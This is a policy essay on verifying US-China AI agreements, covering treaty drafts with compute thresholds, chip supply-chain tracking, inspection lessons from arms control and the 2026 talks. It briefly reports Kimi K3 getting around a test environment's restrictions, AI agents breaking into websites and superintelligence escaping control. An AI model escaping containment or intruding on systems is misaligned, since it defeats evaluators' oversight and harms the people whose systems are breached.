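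The calculation depends on the three bodies being independent of one another. In China, all three would answer to the same Party leadership, so one order could turn all three keys. Chinese courts answer to that leadership too. U.S. courts can restrain officials more effectively, and Lieu's kill-switch bill would let a company challenge an order in a federal appeals court. Critics such as Thierer would rather not create the power at all, and would rely on constitutional protection of speech and on competition between developers.

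Independent audit may be the easiest safeguard for both sides to accept. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. To address the critics' main fear, a government would have to admit these monitors to its own AI projects too, and let them report to the legislature without the project's permission. China has not proposed such monitors, but its standards allow developers to commission outside assessments and describe a role for independent researchers in testing open models.

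Publishing a Chinese model's weights also lets foreigners test it without asking Beijing. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Under the October proposals, exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences, and Colville asks whether these will be just paperwork or a new means of control. If Beijing used the licences to hold back China's most capable models, criminals would find it harder to get copies, but foreign testers would also lose their best way to see what Chinese companies had built.

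## What governments can promise each other and verify

Foreign testers can examine a Chinese model once a company has published its weights, but not a model that the company keeps to itself or a training run they have never heard of. If Beijing promised that no Chinese company would train a model above a certain size, the American government would have to ask whether Beijing could make its companies obey and whether Beijing itself would keep the promise.

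### Losing control and cheating

A government may make a promise sincerely and then fail to enforce it at home. A city like Fuzhou, which hid its bitcoin miners from other officials, could put China in breach of a treaty without Beijing's knowledge. Or a government may control its companies well and cheat on purpose. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took the hospital's records. Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

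Centralised power makes the first failure less likely, because the leadership can close a company or punish a mayor without waiting for a court. But the same power can help a government cheat. It can put a data centre inside a military base, tell the grid company to leave the site out of its records, and imprison anyone who talks. If fear of prison cut each person's chance of reporting a violation from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 287 people reported it would fall from 94 per cent to about 25 per cent.

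The United States has roughly the opposite problem. Journalists, courts and rival companies would make a large project hard to conceal for long, though the wartime Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers. But Washington's promises are less reliable, because the government has no permanent power to make companies report their chips and a new president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025.

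Outsiders often cannot tell whether a government broke its promise or failed to control someone inside its borders. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan confessed in 2004, the government denied any part in the sales, and people still argue about how much the army knew. A state that trained a forbidden model could similarly blame a disobedient company. A treaty can avoid this problem by holding each government responsible for every chip on its territory, but a government that doubts its own control may then refuse to sign.

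### The draft with the lowest limits

The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a colleague, 2025). The agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Companies may train existing models further, using up to 10^23 operations. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval in advance. The developer must hand over its code, data and an estimate of the computation, and may use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must agree in writing before the run starts. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 operations.

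The limits are severe enough that the ban would cover training that was already common two years ago. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

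The rules on chips are just as strict. Any cluster of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared site open to inspection. Governments have 120 days to find, list and gather these clusters. After that, they must update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely. If inspectors cannot establish what a site's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

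Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years, if they used fast 8-bit arithmetic efficiently. An owner below the limit could do small experiments, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident.

The draft also restricts research, including work on training with less compute, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Otherwise the compute needed for a dangerous model would keep falling until ordinary computers were enough. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach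 to AI unnoticed, so the research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that runs the treaty, and each would have a veto. The veto extends to "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. A country must open the site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year, but only if the council agrees unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Both would still have their own intelligence services and all the data that inspectors collect, and using the veto would itself look suspicious. Even so, the veto is a serious weakness in a treaty meant for governments that distrust each other.

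Inspectors would also need good leads. If a country had 2,000 suspicious buildings and inspectors visited 20 at random each year, they would have a 1 per cent annual chance of visiting the right one. The draft requires governments to protect informants and offer them asylum, but a government that is cheating is unlikely to help a witness leave. Scher and colleagues accept that gathering the chips may not give enough assurance if a country undermines its own search.

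### Designs with higher limits

Three other designs from 2025 are less restrictive: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). Koopmanschap and Barten list the three designs' thresholds. The figures in brackets give each speed as an equivalent number of H100s, based on the chip's 16-bit speed.

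| Limit | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Further training of old models banned above | 10^23 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Training needs approval or a licence above | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Clusters banned above | None given | None given | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |
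| Clusters supervised above | 16 H100s | None given | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

Al Ramiah and colleagues are less strict than the second column suggests. They mention 10^25 only as an example of a figure found in regulatory proposals, and write that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. They focus mainly on how to enforce a limit, for example with chips that stop after a set number of operations or need a renewable licence to run. They also propose that experts lower the limit whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute.

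A cap of 10^27 operations on training runs would be much easier to verify than a cap of 10^24. A violator would need about 100,000 H100s to exceed the higher cap within ten months, and that many would be difficult to conceal. Only 100 would be enough to exceed the lower cap in the same time, and no foreign government could be confident of finding them. The lower cap would make the world safer if everyone complied, but it would be easier to break in secret. The higher cap would allow a run twice the size of Grok 4's, and falling compute requirements would soon let developers build very dangerous models without exceeding it.

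### What nuclear and chemical inspectors do

Under older treaties, international inspectors rarely do all the verification themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors then check the accounts with their own measurements, seals and cameras. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

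The Chemical Weapons Convention works in a similar way. Each member sets up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and deals with the international inspectors. Members must also pass laws that bind private firms, as the United States did in 1998. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, with a national regulator registering chips and training runs and foreign inspectors checking a sample. The inspectors might also help the home government by finding companies that had deceived its officials.

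This system is weaker against a government that cheats. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency responded with an additional agreement, approved in 1997, that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity. For AI, inspectors would likewise have to search for hidden data centres as well as check declared ones.

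The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a better rule for challenge inspections than the draft AI treaty. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote against it within 12 hours, so a suspected country cannot block it alone. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared making a false accusation or prompting a retaliatory inspection of their own sites.

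Some inspection arrangements between the United States and the Soviet Union would suit chip factories. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed inspectors to be stationed outside a former missile factory for up to 13 years, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles that came out. They did not need to see the production line. Inspectors at a chip factory could also count what left the building, but they would need to open some boxes because different chips look much alike.

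Other parts of arms control do not carry over to AI. Enriched uranium has no large everyday use outside reactors, and its radiation helps inspectors detect it. The same AI chip can be used for hospital work and a forbidden training run on the same day, and neither use leaves a physical trace. Inspectors can watch a government destroy a missile, but they cannot confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the strongest countries to open their own weapons programmes to inspectors, whereas an AI treaty would have to start with the two leading AI countries.

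### A supply chain with few factories

Governments could avoid much of the search for hidden sites if they tracked every chip from the factory. This is possible because few companies can make the parts. Besides TSMC and ASML, Koopmanschap and Barten point to the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. TSMC also dominates the step that joins memory and processor in one package. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could register nearly all new AI chips.

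The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each AI chip until an operator installs it in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get none, which would give them a reason to join. Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, could take part without other countries recognising it as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

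Tracking new chips does not account for existing ones, and roughly a million of those have no known owner. But chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so hidden stocks would slowly lose their value if nobody could replenish them.

China is already reducing its dependence on this supply chain. By ChinaTalk's count, about half the AI computing power in the country comes from domestic chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Those dates would give the countries that control the current supply chain perhaps two to four years in which they can still withhold something China cannot make. They could have longer, because building a factory that produces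 good chips cheaply takes much more than a working machine.

China's own chip factories would make it harder to pressure China into an agreement, but not necessarily harder to verify one. Advanced chip factories are enormous, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible for now to build one in secret. Inspectors could count chips in Shanghai as well as in Taiwan if China let them in, but other countries could not force it to do so by cutting off supplies.

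### Why a party might break the agreement

Self-sufficiency also makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 100 points and would lose 100 points if caught, because other countries would stop selling it chips. On average, it gains by cheating only if the chance of detection is below 50 per cent. Once it makes all its own chips, it might lose only 30 points if caught, and would gain on average by cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 77 per cent. Inspectors would have to become much better at detecting secret projects to keep the treaty as stable as before.

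A country that expects to become self-sufficient therefore has a reason to delay an agreement, or to sign one and use the time to build factories. To prevent this, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires both the United States and China to approve every sale of chipmaking equipment, and lets the council limit how many AI chips the world produces. China might well see this as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. American export controls make the problem worse in the long run, because each new restriction gives China another reason to replace foreign suppliers.

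The United States would also be tempted to restart its training runs. It has far more AI chips than China, so it could do so on a larger scale, and a president who thought China was cheating might want to act quickly.

The draft allows a country to leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to do that. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but an attack on data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. In practice, if either country broke its promise, the main penalty would be that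 the other stopped keeping its own.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the draft, such as devices that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips. These devices would also give each side's military a way to cripple the other's economy, and a country that makes its own chips could leave the device out of some of them.

All these calculations depend on a secret project being worth having. If leaders believed that even their own superintelligence would probably escape their control, they would expect the project to do them more harm than good and would have no reason to cheat. Neither Xi nor Trump, who has dismissed the danger as a hoax, now seems to believe this strongly enough to be deterred.

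### Whether China could force a pause alone

Since a treaty is so difficult, some people have asked whether one determined government could stop AI development everywhere. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause?* thinks China's leaders could do it if they made it their top priority, because the country's manufacturing capacity might let it survive a war in which it struck every opposing data centre. Another contributor replies that it definitely could not, pointing out that the United States failed to keep the Taliban out of power in Afghanistan, a far smaller country.

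The sceptic is closer to the truth. China could probably not force a pause by attacking American data centres without provoking nuclear retaliation and a world war. It could more plausibly seize or blockade Taiwan, which would stop most production of advanced chips, but American companies would keep the chips they have. One million H100-equivalents, a small part of the American stock, could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, nearly seven times the number used to train Grok 4. Losing Taiwan's production would slow the growth of computing power for years without preventing training runs larger than any in the past, and the crisis might push both governments into military AI projects.

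China could also restrict mineral exports. It previously banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Manufacturers have stocks and can find other suppliers at a higher price, so restrictions would cause delays at most.

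If China stopped only its own companies, American ones would continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by China alone would gain even less, since the leading companies are American. A Chinese halt might still have some political effect. American companies often justify their speed by pointing to China, and that argument would be harder to sustain if foreigners could verify the halt. China would in effect be inviting an agreement, which the United States could refuse.

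### US-China talks and the United Nations in 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about incidents, but they had not agreed to limit anything they build. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify that either country complied.

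At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to new AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that officials then proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At their second summit, in Washington in September, the leaders agreed to create a communication channel for incidents and a regular AI Dialogue.

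In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the line. These details matter because if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents have broken into websites, Washington would have to convince Beijing within hours that it had not ordered an attack. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

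Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, only days after new American chip restrictions came out. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of the technology, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

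The United Nations has attracted more countries but has less influence over the two that matter most. Its new scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Security Council later discussed AI, but IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticizes it for not taking up a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for compulsory risk assessments and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

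In October, about 400 scientists asked for a narrower body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and keep a register of serious incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) adds that six American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House a month earlier, and that the accord had no formal means of enforcement.

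On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The summit's final declaration is a non-binding political appeal. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, suggested that small countries could, without waiting for a treaty, refuse to buy AI services unless the contract lets them switch the service off.

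### Promises that governments could check now

Governments have often limited their agreements to what they could observe. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and left limits on warheads for later. Governments could make similar choices about AI agreements.

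| Promise | How the other side could check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every data centre above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Satellite images, trade records and a few visits | Sites that a government deliberately hides |
| Build no new data centre above an agreed power limit | Satellite images of construction and cooling equipment | Several smaller sites linked by fibre |
| Stop companies from publishing the weights of certain dangerous models | Anyone can see a publication | Theft, and arguments about which models are dangerous |
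| Report serious AI incidents | Each side can detect many attacks on its own networks | Incidents that stay inside a laboratory |
| Train no model above 10^27 operations | Inspectors rerun samples of the declared training | No tested equipment that both sides trust |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Almost no way to check | Secret military software |

The promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models is perhaps the easiest to verify, because anyone can see a breach. Keeping it also protects both governments, since criminals and terrorists could use an open model against either. But they would have to agree on a test for dangerous abilities, and China's companies depend more on open models to win foreign users. The two governments could begin with models that give substantial help with biological weapons, where their interests differ least.

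A limit on new, very large data centres would slow the largest training runs, and other governments could check compliance by satellite without anyone's permission. It would favour the United States, which already has more large data centres, so China would probably demand a higher limit for itself or some American reductions. Exchanging lists of existing sites would be less contentious. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 included a similar exchange of coordinates and site diagrams. The lists would reveal little that intelligence services don't already know about the largest sites, but if one side found an undeclared site, it would learn early that the other couldn't be trusted.

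A cap on training would need more preparation. Each country could open one data centre to the other's inspectors and measuring devices, train a harmless model there, and let the inspectors try to work out what had happened. If they failed, neither country would have lost any military secrets. Even before a simple exchange of lists, Congress would have to make American owners report their sites, and Beijing would have to connect the data centres still missing from its platform and find any that officials had concealed.
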